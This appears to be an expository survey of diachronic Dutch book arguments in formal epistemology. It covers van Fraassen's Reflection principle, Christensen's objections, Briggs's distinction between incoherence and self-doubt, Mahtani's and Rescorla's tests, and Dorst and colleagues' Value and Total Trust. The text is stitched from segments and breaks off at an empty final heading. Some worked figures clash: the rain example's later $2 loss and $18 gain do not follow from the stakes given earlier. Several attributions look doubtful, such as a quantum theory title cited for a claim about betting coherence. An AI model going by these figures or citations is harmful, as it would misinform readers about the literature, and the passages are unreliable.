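The drug LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone's credence that she can fly is 0.01 today, and she is certain that she will be under the influence of LSQ tomorrow and that her credence will then be 0.99. Reflection requires her to raise it to 0.99 now. She plainly should not, because, as Briggs says, taking the drug is not evidence that she can fly.

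If she ignores the advice, though, she loses money. Today the bookie pays her 1 cent for a ticket worth $1 if she can fly, and tomorrow he sells it back to her for 99 cents. He makes 98 cents without any secret information, because she knows about the drug too.

The problem arises even for someone who isn't certain that anything will go wrong. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that she will be 99 percent confident tomorrow that she is the Messiah. She now thinks such confidence would be the result of a breakdown, so her credence in being the Messiah, given that future confidence, is close to 0. Reflection requires it to be 0.99. Van Fraassen's bookie can exploit the difference to take about 99 cents from her if the tickets pay $10,000. She could avoid the loss by becoming certain that she will never have such a breakdown, but she has no grounds for that certainty.

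*Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) retells another of Christensen's cases, in which Reflection conflicts with the laws of probability. Let C be the claim that none of the person's credences tomorrow will be above 0.90. She thinks there is a small chance that a different drug will make her 95 percent confident of C. If it does, C will be false, because 0.95 is above 0.90. Her credence in C, conditional on her credence in C being 0.95 tomorrow, must therefore be 0 by the laws of probability, but Reflection requires it to be 0.95. She can't satisfy both unless she rules out the drug's effect completely.

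One reply is that beliefs produced in this way don't count. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends Reflection against such cases by first arguing that it doesn't apply to days when a person will be dead and so have no opinions. He extends this to days when she will be too impaired to have opinions of her own. On his view, what she says under hypnosis or in her sleep is not her opinion, however sincere it sounds.

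Christensen thinks an agent who will still be in control should commit herself to reasoning well. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should answer that, because she has been forewarned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains start to require more pain when the condition gets worse.

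This works better for the scientist than for LSQ. A person might take the drug and still do arithmetic correctly, follow a conversation and quote sensible prices for everything except her own ability to fly. It would be odd to say that she has no opinions that day. Van Fraassen admits that there are intermediate cases, such as a diner who is confident of being able to drive home after wine and brandy. And even if the drugged belief doesn't count, so that she satisfies Reflection, she will still pay 99 cents for the ticket. The bookie then makes the same 98 cents from someone who has not violated the principle.

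### Profiting from any change of mind

To explain what has gone wrong, Christensen turns to the prescient bookie, who knows a person's future credences before she does.

Suppose her credence that a friend will come to dinner is 0.30. Within the hour she will hear whether he is in town, and she thinks it equally likely that he is or isn't. If he is, her credence will rise to 0.60, and if he isn't, it will fall to 0. Those two values average 0.30, her present credence. She also satisfies Reflection in its full form, because her credence will be 0.60 only if he is in town, and her present credence that he will come, given that he is in town, is 0.60.

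The bookie can buy a $1 ticket on the friend's coming from her now and sell it back in an hour, or do the reverse. His profits in cents are:

| | Her credence rises to 0.60 | Her credence falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys now at 30, sells back later | +30 | −30 |
| Sells now at 30, buys back later | −30 | +30 |
| Prescient bookie, who picks the right side | +30 | +30 |

A bookie without foresight cannot find a combination of trades that always wins. By her reckoning, every trade he makes now has an expected profit of zero. So does every trade he makes an hour from now, because Reflection makes her present conditional credence match the price she will quote then. His total expected profit is therefore zero, so his profit cannot be positive in every case she considers possible.

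The prescient bookie profits whenever the agent's credence changes, however slightly, so to be safe from him she must never change her mind. Christensen calls this demand Calcification. If losing to a prescient bookie were a sign of irrationality, it would be irrational to learn anything.

Even a careful agent can end up with a sure loss of this kind. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks on Sunday that Monday is as likely to be cloudy as not. She bets £5 at even odds that it won't be. On Monday she looks at the sky and her credence in cloud rises to 0.9, so her expected loss is now £4. She then accepts a bet that wins her £2 if it is cloudy and costs her £9 if it isn't. Together the two bets lose her £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't, but the second bet was sensible because it reduced her expected loss to £3.10.

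### The married couple

Christensen thinks the argument for Calcification fails because beliefs held at different times don't have to cohere with each other. A person who believes something today and its opposite tomorrow has not contradicted herself in the way she would by believing both today. He argues that a bookie's ability to profit from the mismatch is no criticism of her unless there is some independent reason why her later beliefs should fit her earlier ones. He doesn't rest his objection on the prescient bookie knowing more than she does, although that is the obvious explanation of why the bookie wins.

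Defenders of Reflection can object that van Fraassen's bookie is not prescient, so the absurdity of Calcification may show only that betting with foresight is unfair. Christensen answers with bets against two people, which also require no foresight.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, quote Christensen's first example, the Double Agent Dutch Book. Christensen is out shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 0.25 and hers is 0.50. A bookie makes a bet with him that costs him $3 if it rains and wins him $1 if it doesn't, then makes one with her that wins her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it doesn't. Each of them thinks their own bet is fair, but together they lose $1 whether or not it rains.

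The Double Agent Dutch Strategy copies van Fraassen's bets more closely. Suppose the husband thinks that his wife is too gloomy about the weather. He is 50 percent confident that her credence in rain is 0.50, and given that it is, his own credence in rain is 0.30. The bookie proceeds as follows:

1. He buys from the husband, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The husband refunds the price if his wife's credence is not 0.50.
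2. He sells the husband, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if her credence is 0.50.
3. He walks across the shop and asks her. If her credence is 0.50, he sells her a $1 rain ticket for 50 cents.

If her credence is 0.50, the couple loses 20 cents on the rain tickets and makes 10 cents on the side bet. If it is anything else, they lose the 10 cents they paid for the side bet. Either way they are 10 cents poorer, and the bookie didn't have to predict what she would tell him. As Miller points out about books of this kind, the couple needn't disagree, as long as one of them thinks they do.

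To protect their joint account from such bets, the husband would have to satisfy a principle Christensen calls Solidarity: his credence in any claim, given that his wife's credence in it is r, must be r. This is Reflection with a spouse in place of a future self. It would require him to treat her as an expert on everything, including subjects he knows she is badly informed about. Christensen concludes that if the couple's loss doesn't support Solidarity, the loss to van Fraassen's bookie doesn't support Reflection.

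Some philosophers think the couple can be faulted for their losses. Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, talks to his wife before investing a significant sum of their shared money, and doubts that a couple could reasonably keep losing joint funds when they could so easily confer. Easwaran and Stern think it depends on what the couple is doing. The two can harmlessly disagree about rain in the car park, but if they are in the shop buying that evening's dinner, the wife might choose strawberries and cheese for a picnic while the husband chooses a roast to eat by the fire, and they would waste money on a meal they won't eat. They should talk and agree about the weather, or buy something that works rain or shine, such as pasta.

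But this gives them a reason only to compromise, and Solidarity demands much more. Any of several compromises would do, and neither has to regard the other as an expert. Easwaran and Stern agree with Christensen that there is no general duty to cohere with other people or with one's past and future selves. They think a duty arises when the parties share a goal and can coordinate. A person who knows that she will take LSQ may well share goals with her drugged self, but she can do little to coordinate their beliefs about flying.

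### Whether foresight is the fault

Christensen's diagnosis covers both Calcification and Reflection, but Calcification has a simpler explanation. Suppose the person waiting to hear about her dinner guest has the same foresight as the prescient bookie. She knows that her credence will be 0.60 in an hour, yet she still quotes a price of 30 cents. She already violates Reflection, because she is certain of a future credence that differs from her present one. The bookie's foresight gives him no advantage, and van Fraassen's bookie could have done the same thing.

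Bradley makes a similar point about the clouds. If the person knew on Sunday that Monday's sky would raise her credence to 0.9, she would raise it on Sunday and refuse the first bet. If she doesn't know which way her credence will move, a bookie with the same information doesn't know which side of the first bet to take.

Calcification therefore adds something to Reflection only when the bookie knows more than the person. We can block Calcification by requiring the two to have the same information, without deciding whether beliefs at different times should cohere. Christensen seems to have given up a good explanation too quickly, and he later used a similar one himself. According to Miller, he argued in 2007 that a Dutch book against people who are wrong about their own present credences is not genuine, because the bookie knows something about those credences that they don't.

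The same requirement doesn't rule out the LSQ case so easily. On the first day both parties know about the drug. On the second day the bookie could have an advantage if the drug also makes the agent forget that she took it. If she remembers, she has reason to return to her earlier opinion. Bradley avoids this complication by replacing the drug with a conversion. A person knows that she is about to go through some process, perhaps a religious one, after which she will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. She forgets nothing and learns nothing relevant, but her earlier and later selves each think the other is wrong. She can know the terms of every bet on both days and still accept them all, because on each day the bets she accepts reduce the loss she expects from the other day's bets.

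Christensen is right that the bookie's foresight is only part of the problem. A bookie who knows no more than this person does can still take her money, and before the conversion she may have been entirely reasonable to distrust the beliefs she was about to acquire.

### Coherence for the sake of planning

If beliefs at different times need not cohere, Lewis's argument for Conditionalization is in doubt too. A married couple can take the place of the prospector who would move to 0.4 instead of 0.6 on finding copper. The husband is 60 percent confident that the site is worth mining if the sample contains copper. The wife will read the sample, and if she finds copper, her credence that the site is worth mining will be 0.4. Lewis's bookie can sell the conditional ticket to the husband and buy the later ticket from the wife, and their joint account loses the same 10 cents. Yet nobody would say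 that a husband's conditional credences must match his wife's conclusions. Christensen accepts Conditionalization, as Miller notes, so he gives up one of the main arguments for a rule he wants to keep.

Briggs thinks Christensen gives up too much. People use their beliefs to draw inferences and make plans, and they can't do either if their earlier and later beliefs have no more to do with each other than the beliefs of two strangers. The coherence they need must leave them free to change their minds, but it should rule out adopting a policy for revising beliefs that leads to changes that make no sense given what they believe now. Briggs thinks Conditionalization is strict enough to do this without being too strict.

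The prospector's case does differ from the couple's. She can choose today how she will respond to the sample and will have to act on the result, whereas the husband doesn't choose how his wife will respond.

Miller objects to Christensen on different grounds, using a comparison from computing. In a "Byzantine failure", a component reports arbitrary values and nothing in the system corrects them. Two diners who add up the same bill and get different totals have this kind of fault, and Miller thinks a single person whose beliefs conflict over time has it too. Miller sees no principled reason to condemn only the errors that a bookie can exploit with simultaneous bets. The comparison fits arithmetic mistakes but not every difference of opinion. A husband and wife may disagree because they have read different forecasts, and the person who hears that her friend is out of town has made no mistake.

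Briggs's appeal to planning doesn't defend Reflection against the LSQ example either. Someone who expects to take the drug tomorrow should lock the windows and give her wallet to a friend today, and she will do this only if she distrusts her future beliefs. Planning gives her a reason to choose a good rule for changing her beliefs, but not to trust changes that she expects to break that rule.

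## Briggs on incoherence and self-doubt

The prospector who moves to 0.4 on finding copper violates Conditionalization, while someone who expects to take LSQ only thinks she will violate it. Briggs argues that the two diachronic Dutch books differ in the same way, because Lewis's bookie exposes incoherence and van Fraassen's exposes only self-doubt. Self-doubt is Briggs's term for suspecting that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. If Briggs is right, a philosopher can accept the argument for Conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection without agreeing with Christensen that beliefs at different times need not cohere.

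### Holding the bets fixed

Briggs begins with all-or-nothing beliefs. If someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, her beliefs can't both be true. But someone who believes that she holds both of these beliefs could be right about that, and she may have good evidence for it. She still can't be right about everything, because either she is wrong about what she believes or one of her two beliefs about the rain is false.

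The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something similar about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". It sounds absurd but, unlike "It is raining and it is not raining", it describes a possible situation that anyone can coherently suppose.

Briggs turns this into a "suppositional test" for bets. The test takes bets that the person's actual credences make fair and works out what those same bets would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different and she would never have made them. If the bets lose in every world, they reveal incoherence. If they lose only in worlds where she has the credences that make them fair, they are still a Dutch book, but they reveal only self-doubt.

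A person has credence 0.3 that the red boat will win a race, 0.3 that the blue boat will win, and 0.8 that one or the other will. Since only one boat can win, the last credence should be 0.6. A bookie buys a $1 ticket on each boat from her for 30 cents, and sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if either boat wins. The payoffs cancel whoever wins, so she loses 20 cents. She would lose it even in worlds where her credences are coherent, because the payoffs don't depend on her credences.

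A second person has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, as she should, but she suspects, with 10 percent confidence, that her credence in "red or blue" is 0.2 too high. For 2 cents the bookie sells her a ticket that pays 20 cents if her suspicion is correct. Her credences are in fact fine, so she is bound to lose the 2 cents. (Briggs's full version adds tickets on the race, conditional on her suspicion being correct, so that she would lose in that case too. At her actual prices those tickets cancel out.) In a world where her credences did break the law, the same bets would leave her 18 cents ahead. They therefore reveal only self-doubt, even though the bookie makes them all at once.

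The test is less straightforward for Conditionalization. When the prospector learns that there is copper, she ends up with three bets that lose her 10 cents whether or not the site is worth mining. In a world without copper, the same bets could leave her 30 cents ahead, as they could when she mistook pyrites for copper. Briggs excludes such worlds by adopting Lewis's assumption that she cannot mistake her evidence. Once she has learned that there is copper, only worlds with copper count, and she is incoherent because she loses 10 cents in all of them.

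The result for reflection is different. In Christensen's rain example, suppose the person's later credence is 0.30, not the 0.50 she distrusts. The bookie never offers the third bet, and she loses $2. But in a world where her later credence is 0.50 and the day stays dry, the two bets she made would leave her $18 ahead.

If her credence reaches 0.50, she has made the change she distrusted, and Briggs follows Maher in counting this as a failure to conditionalize. But she violates Reflection just by thinking that such a change might happen, and Briggs sees nothing wrong with thinking so when a person has reason to expect the change.

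### Trusting a later self who conditionalizes

Briggs keeps Reflection for people without such doubts. Qualified Reflection says that P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r for anyone who meets two conditions:

- She is certain that she will conditionalize. Whichever evidence B she gets, her new credence in A will be P₀(A | B).
- She is certain that her evidence will be true, so P₀(B | P₁(B) = 1) = 1.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her present credences, that the things she might learn form a partition, and that she can reasonably be certain that Conditionalization is the right rule.

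The proof involves no bets. By the first condition, her later credence in A will be r exactly when she learns one of the Bs for which P₀(A | B) = r. By the second, she will learn B only if it is true. Exactly one of the Bs is true and she will learn one of them, so she will learn B if and only if it is true. From her point of view, then, "my credence in A will be r" amounts to "one of these Bs is true". The ratio formula gives:

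P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = Σ P₀(A | B) P₀(B) / Σ P₀(B) = r × Σ P₀(B) / Σ P₀(B) = r

The sums run over the Bs that would take her to r.

For example, suppose a laboratory will tell the prospector that her sample contains copper, silver or neither, and her credences in these are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A report of copper or silver would make her 0.6 confident that the site is worth mining, and a report of neither would make her 0.1 confident. Her credence that she will end up at 0.6 is therefore 0.5. Her credence that she will end up at 0.6 and that the site is worth mining is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.3. Her credence that the site is worth mining, given that she will end up at 0.6, is therefore 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6.

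Qualified Reflection can still require a person to give up a belief before the contrary evidence arrives. In a case Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will conditionalize on it, she should lower her confidence now by as much as she expects to lower it later. Briggs accepts this result, and it seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is relevant to how good this scientist's own evidence is likely to be.

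### Correcting for expected mistakes

Few people are certain that they will always conditionalize, and Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to anyone with even a slight doubt. For them Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

The correction D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support, supposing that she ends up at r. If she expects r to be too low, D is negative. Briggs defines it as:

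D = Σ [r − P₀(A | W)] × P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r)

Each W combines one thing she might learn with the claim that her later credence in A will be r.

Briggs applies this to a case much like Maher's coin toss, in which the adviser is a magician called Persi. Persi's friend is 90 percent sure that he knows how a fair coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. She will again believe him completely. How confident should she be now that the coin landed heads, given that she will later be certain it did?

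If Persi reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he has guessed correctly and a 5 percent chance that he has guessed wrongly. His report therefore supports a credence of 0.95, but she will move to 1. She thinks it 50 percent likely that he will report heads, so:

D = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05

Her credence in heads, given her later certainty, should be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95.

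Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing. She could in principle use this to tell the two cases apart, but she will be convinced either way. A quick report of heads has probability 0.05 and supports a credence of only 0.5. A slow one has probability 0.45 and supports certainty. The correction is:

D = [(1 − 0.5) × 0.05 + (1 − 1) × 0.45] / 0.5 = 0.05

The answer is again 0.95. In the first version, she is sure to be slightly overconfident if he reports heads. In the second, she will probably be right to be certain but has a small chance of being badly overconfident.

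Distorted Reflection places no new demand on her. Multiplying out the sum shows that D equals r minus P₀(A | P₁(A) = r), so the equation holds for anyone who obeys the laws of probability. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a number that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. The profit of van Fraassen's bookie is proportional to D, the gap between r and her present conditional credence, so he makes more when she distrusts her future credence more. With $1 tickets on heads, he would make 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 cents, from Persi's friend.

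D can be zero even for someone who expects to make mistakes, if the possible errors in each direction cancel out. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe such a person, "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but has no tendency to err in one direction. Joe satisfies Reflection, but Briggs thinks this is partly luck, because Joe would have to depart from it if he learned more about how he errs.

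### When she knows her own later credence

Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012) that the suppositional test wrongly classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. For Conditionalization, Briggs counts only worlds that agree with what the person has learned. For Reflection, Briggs also counts worlds where the person's later credence differs from its actual value. But if she knows her later credence, it is part of her evidence. In the rain example, that evidence excludes the worlds in which her two bets would have made her $18. She loses $2 in all the remaining worlds, so she is incoherent by Briggs's test.

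Mahtani illustrates the problem with Talbott's spaghetti example, changed so that the person only suspects that she will forget her dinner. Briggs regards her as merely self-doubting. But if we add that someone will later offer her a bet on what she ate, and that her response will show her what her credence is, she counts as incoherent by the suppositional test, even though we have added only some self-knowledge.

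Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani. On this stricter view, a coherent person has to know for certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani thinks this sets the bar too high. She describes a chess spectator who hears from a very reliable master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules, so she has all the information she needs to work out which player it is. She goes through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but isn't quite certain that she made no mistake. By Briggs's stricter standard she is incoherent, which seems unreasonable. The reply also undermines Briggs's original distinction, since suspecting that one might fail to conditionalize was supposed to be self-doubt rather than incoherence.

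Rescorla finds Mahtani's objection convincing, and it does seem fatal to the test. It does much less damage to the rest of Briggs's account. Mahtani herself relies on the distinction between incoherence and self-doubt when she says that the test misclassifies people, and the proofs of Qualified and Distorted Reflection don't use the test.

### Changing what the words mean

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, later proposed her own test for incoherence, modelled on logical inconsistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true, where an interpretation can change the meaning of words like "whale" but not of logical words like "not" and "all". Similarly, people are incoherent if they would accept bets that together lose them money under every interpretation of the sentences they are betting on. Someone with credence 0.6 in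 "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in "not all whales are mammals" fails this test. He would pay £1.10 in total for two tickets, one on each sentence, that pay £1 if the sentence is true. Exactly one ticket wins, so he loses 10 pence whatever "whales" means.

Mahtani tests Reflection on Delia, who is 70 percent confident that kebabs are healthy. She is 20 percent confident that she will be drunk by 10 p.m. and 90 percent confident of it, but supposing this doesn't change her present opinion. The bookie makes van Fraassen's three bets:

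1. For 4 pence he sells her a ticket that pays 20 pence if her credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9.
2. For 70 pence he buys from her a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy. She refunds the price if her credence at 10 p.m. is not 0.9.
3. If it is 0.9, he sells her an ordinary £1 ticket on kebabs for 90 pence.

On the normal reading, Delia always loses 4 pence. But suppose that "credence" means half of what we call credence, and that Delia gets drunk and becomes 90 percent confident. "Delia's credence is 0.9" is then false, because half of 0.9 is 0.45. She loses 4 pence on the side bet and refunds the conditional ticket, but the third bet still stands because the bookie acts on the number he sees. If "kebabs are healthy" is true, she makes 10 pence on the third bet and finishes 6 pence ahead. Mahtani concludes that the bets do not show Delia to be incoherent, because she does not lose under every interpretation.

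Mahtani thinks the argument for Conditionalization passes this test, although she leaves open whether we should accept it, partly because people who forget things violate Conditionalization without seeming incoherent. Her example is Fred, a science student whose credences match Delia's numerically. He is 70 percent confident of a hypothesis given an experimental result E, but will become 90 percent confident of it if he learns E. Mahtani says that Fred loses 4 pence under every interpretation, but this is true only of interpretations that make "E" true whenever he is certain of it. If we reinterpret "E" as a falsehood while he is certain of it, he refunds the conditional ticket, keeps the later one and can finish 6 pence ahead, as Delia did.

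Rescorla's improved bets would close this gap. On the second day the bookie sells Fred another conditional ticket, which is void if "E" is false. Then either both tickets are void or neither is, whatever "E" means.

But the same change restores the argument for Reflection, provided that Delia is sure to know her own credence at 10 p.m. Whatever her credence is, the bookie offers her a ticket on kebabs for 90 pence, with a refund if her credence is not 0.9. She has no objection, because she either thinks the price is fair or expects a refund. She therefore makes the same three bets whatever her credence is, and together they lose 4 pence in every possible world and under every interpretation of "credence". She is incoherent by Mahtani's test, and also by Briggs's test, even without excluding any worlds. So neither test separates Reflection from Conditionalization for people who are sure to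 know their own later credences.

Pust's *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by questioning what counts as a logical word. There are logics of necessity, knowledge and belief as well as of "and" and "all", and no clear principle excludes a logic of credence. If there is one, "my present credence" keeps its meaning under every interpretation, just as "not" does. Delia can then no longer escape by reinterpreting the phrase as half-credence.

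Pust also argues that coherence involves more than logical form. Rational people are certain that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but this isn't a truth of standard logic. Suppose someone gives credence 0.6 to a ball's being red all over and 0.6 to its being green all over. She would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the ball is red all over and the other worth $1 if it is green all over, though at most one can pay out. But if "green" meant "round", both could pay out, so she would pass Mahtani's test. Mahtani acknowledges that her test can also wrongly count people as incoherent. The sentence "there are at least two things" contains only logical words, so anyone who is less than certain of it fails the test.

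Rescorla rejects reinterpretation altogether. Two people who make a bet are betting on a particular claim, so what they would have won if their words had meant something else is irrelevant.

### Evidence that may be false

Rescorla separates the two principles by requiring a sure loss even when the evidence is false. This matters because violating Reflection can conflict with conditionalizing on true evidence. Suppose a person will learn whether her later credence in A is r, and her present credence in A, conditional on her later credence being r, is some other number n. If she learns that her later credence is r, Conditionalization requires her to adopt n. Her later credence is then n, so what she learned was false.

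If evidence must be true, she can't conditionalize on this evidence, and van Fraassen's bookie profits as a result. If evidence can be false, she can conditionalize, like the person with the faulty brain scan, and Rescorla's theorem protects her. People who follow any other rule have no such protection, so Rescorla concludes that the Dutch book argument for Conditionalization does not extend to Reflection.

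The protection depends heavily on how strong the required loss is. Rescorla's appendix contains a simple model of a person who violates Reflection while conditionalizing on false evidence. For example, suppose she is 25 percent confident that a water tank is full and 75 percent confident that it is empty. She is certain that her gauge is wired backwards, but also that she will become certain of whatever it shows. Her present credence that the tank is full, given that she will later be certain it is full, is 0, whereas Reflection requires 1.

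A bookie can plan to sell her, for $1, a $1 ticket on whatever she becomes certain of. She already expects to lose $1 whether the tank is full or empty. This is not a sure loss by Rescorla's definition, because she would break even if the gauge were right. Rescorla counts such cases because a person can be certain that something won't happen and still have to treat it as possible. This definition is defensible, but it means that she avoids a sure loss only because of cases to which she gives zero credence.

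Rescorla grants that there may be a good Dutch book argument for Reflection that applies to people who cannot be wrong or uncertain about their own credences, but thinks no such people exist. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for Conditionalization succeeds.

McNamara and Zhang argue that Lewis's Dutch book rests on a hidden assumption, and that without it, people whose intuitive credences in "if" sentences conflict with Conditionalization may be safe from the bookie. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) reverses Briggs's ranking of the two principles. It presents Reflection as a requirement of coherence, but denies that coherence alone requires a gambler to follow Conditionalization once an event has happened. Lewis's argument indeed does not apply to people who have no rule for changing their beliefs, and neither does Briggs's defence of Conditionalization as a constraint on policies.

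In a 2025 journal article, Zollman and Dorst use self-knowledge to distinguish two people who violate Reflection. One always knows her own credences but is disposed to take seriously tomorrow a possibility she rules out today. She loses to the bookie in all three betting arrangements they consider. The other doesn't always know her own credences, and whether she loses depends on the arrangement and on how reliably she acts on credences she doesn't know she has.

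## Giving the bookie the same limits as the person

Lewis did not let his bookie know more than the prospector. Zollman and Dorst also forbid the bookie to work out anything she couldn't, which may include the answers to NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Exam timetabling is an example. Suppose a person has credence 0.5 that a school can fit 400 exams into 30 sessions without a clash. She and the bookie both have the lists of pupils and subjects, which determine the answer. If he can solve such problems and she can't, he will always know which side of the bet to take, through no fault of hers.

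On their definition, a person is incoherent over time if a bookie with her evidence and her limits has a strategy that she could know in advance will cost her money. Both may know how she would respond to each thing she might learn. But if a surgeon secretly tampers with her brain overnight, a bookie who profits from the change has not shown that she is incoherent, because she could not have anticipated the tampering.

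The definition excuses a limit only if we don't already regard it as irrational, so we have to decide which limits are irrational. This is hardest to decide when the limit is a person's ignorance of her own credences.

### Two people and a coin

Zollman and Dorst compare two people who both fit their earlier coin example. Each has a credence of 0.5 in heads today. If the coin lands heads, each will be certain of it tomorrow, and if it lands tails, each will stay at 0.5, so their expected future credence in heads is 0.75.

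Each of them knows today that heads would convince her. If she finds tomorrow that she is still unsure, she should infer that the coin landed tails. The two fail to do this for different reasons.

The unstable person knows her own credences but changes her mind about how she responds to coins. Today she is certain that if the coin lands heads, she will be convinced that it did, so she gives a credence of 0 to its landing heads without convincing her. Tomorrow, if the coin lands tails, she will know that she is unsure how it landed, and she will give that same possibility a credence of 0.5.

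The non-introspective person remembers that she would have become certain of heads if the coin had landed heads, but she doesn't always know what her credences are. After tails, her credence in heads is 0.5, and so is her credence that she is certain of heads. She can't infer tails from being unsure because she doesn't know that she is unsure.

### Three kinds of bookie

One kind of bookie waits for the person to post her prices and then decides how to trade. Today he buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If she posts a price of $1 for heads tomorrow, the coin must have landed heads, so his ticket pays and he does nothing more. If she posts 50 cents, the coin must have landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for 50 cents each. He makes 50 cents either way without looking at the coin.

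The unstable person has no defence against the bookie, but the non-introspective person does if she pays attention to the price she is about to post. When she sees that she is going to write 50 cents, she learns that her credence is 0.5, which could only happen after tails. She then cuts her price for heads to zero, and the bookie loses the 50 cents he paid for his ticket. Zollman and Dorst distinguish this from the trick of rescaling incoherent credences before posting them, because she has learned something new.

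A second kind of bookie sees no prices. He makes offers, and the person accepts any bet she doesn't expect to lose money on. Today he buys ten $1 tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents, as a test. If she accepts, the coin landed heads, and his other nine tickets pay $9. If she refuses, the coin landed tails, and he sells her the ten tickets and ten more for a total of $10. The unstable person loses $4.99 if the coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails. The non-introspective person can learn from her own refusal that the coin landed tails. If she does, she turns down the twenty tickets and keeps her $5.

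The third kind of bookie must decide today on every offer he will make on both days, and he can't change his plans in response to anything she does. In return, his tickets can pay any amount in any situation, including situations that depend on her future credences. He can still beat the unstable person with two bets. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

| | Heads, and it convinces her | Heads, but she stays unsure | Tails |
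|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

Today she is certain that the middle column won't happen, so she expects to make 50 cents on the first bet. If she is unsure tomorrow, she will think the last two columns are equally likely and expect to make $2 on the second bet. If she became convinced because the coin landed heads, the second bet is void and she doesn't mind accepting it. But she loses at least $1 in every case.

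The non-introspective person is safe from this bookie, even if she never learns anything from her own actions.

### Leaving decisions to a future self

Her protection comes from a condition called Value. A person satisfies it if, for any decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice to her future self as by choosing now. The non-introspective person satisfies Value because tomorrow she will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth. Suppose someone offers her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If she has to decide today, she will buy it and expect to make 10 cents. If she can wait, she will refuse it after heads and make 60 cents after tails, so she expects to make 30 cents.

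*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proves that a bookie who fixes his offers in advance can guarantee a profit from someone exactly when she violates Value. If she violates it, she would rather make some decision today than leave it to her future self. The bookie makes her face that decision tomorrow, and today sells her a bet that pays the difference between what the choice she prefers now would pay and what the choice she makes tomorrow will pay, minus a small fee. She expects to gain from this bet, but after tomorrow's choice she has lost exactly the fee. If she satisfies Value, no such scheme works, because she doesn't expect to lose by either day's choice. She can decline to bet on either day, which protects her today, and Value ensures the same for tomorrow.

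The person who expects to take LSQ violates Value. Today she would refuse to buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if she can fly, but she knows that tomorrow she would buy it. The bookie can plan to buy the ticket from her today for 49 cents and sell it to her tomorrow for 50. So fixing the offers in advance doesn't protect people who have good reason to distrust their future beliefs, whom Briggs would call self-doubting rather than incoherent.

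Neither Value nor the expectation form of Reflection implies the other. The non-introspective person satisfies Value but not the expectation form. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a person satisfies the expectation form but not Value. Her credence in rain is 0.5 today, and tomorrow it will be 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. Those two credences average 0.5, so the bookie with a credence ticket makes nothing from her. But a bookie who plans to offer her an even $1 bet tomorrow, on whichever side she likes, will always win it.

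### Trusting above a threshold

Dorst and colleagues also express Value as a relation between present and future estimates, which they call Total Trust:

E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, E₀ is the person's present estimate of it, and E₁ is her future estimate. Her present estimate of X, conditional on her future estimate being at least t, must be at least t. When X is a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true, her estimates are her credences in that claim. For example, her present credence in rain tomorrow, conditional on her future credence in it being at least 0.7, must be at least 0.7.

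Reflection uses exact numbers where Total Trust uses thresholds, and the difference matters for people who don't know their own credences. The non-introspective person is certain today that the coin will land tails, conditional on her credence in tails tomorrow being 0.5. Reflection requires her to be exactly 0.5 confident on that condition, whereas Total Trust requires only that she be at least 0.5 confident. Dorst and colleagues argue that thresholds are appropriate because learning that an expert is confident of something can only be a further reason to believe it, even if the expert doesn't know how confident he is.

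Total Trust has to cover all quantities, not just claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a version for claims, including credences in one claim given another, and conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. Two of his co-authors found a counterexample using a computer. In it, a person gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet would win her $29 in the first, lose her $3 in the second and lose her $13 in the third. Whatever her future credences are, she will expect to make at least 30 cents on the bet. But she now expects to lose 26 cents, so she should not leave this choice to her future self, even though she satisfies the version for claims.

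### When Value and Reflection coincide

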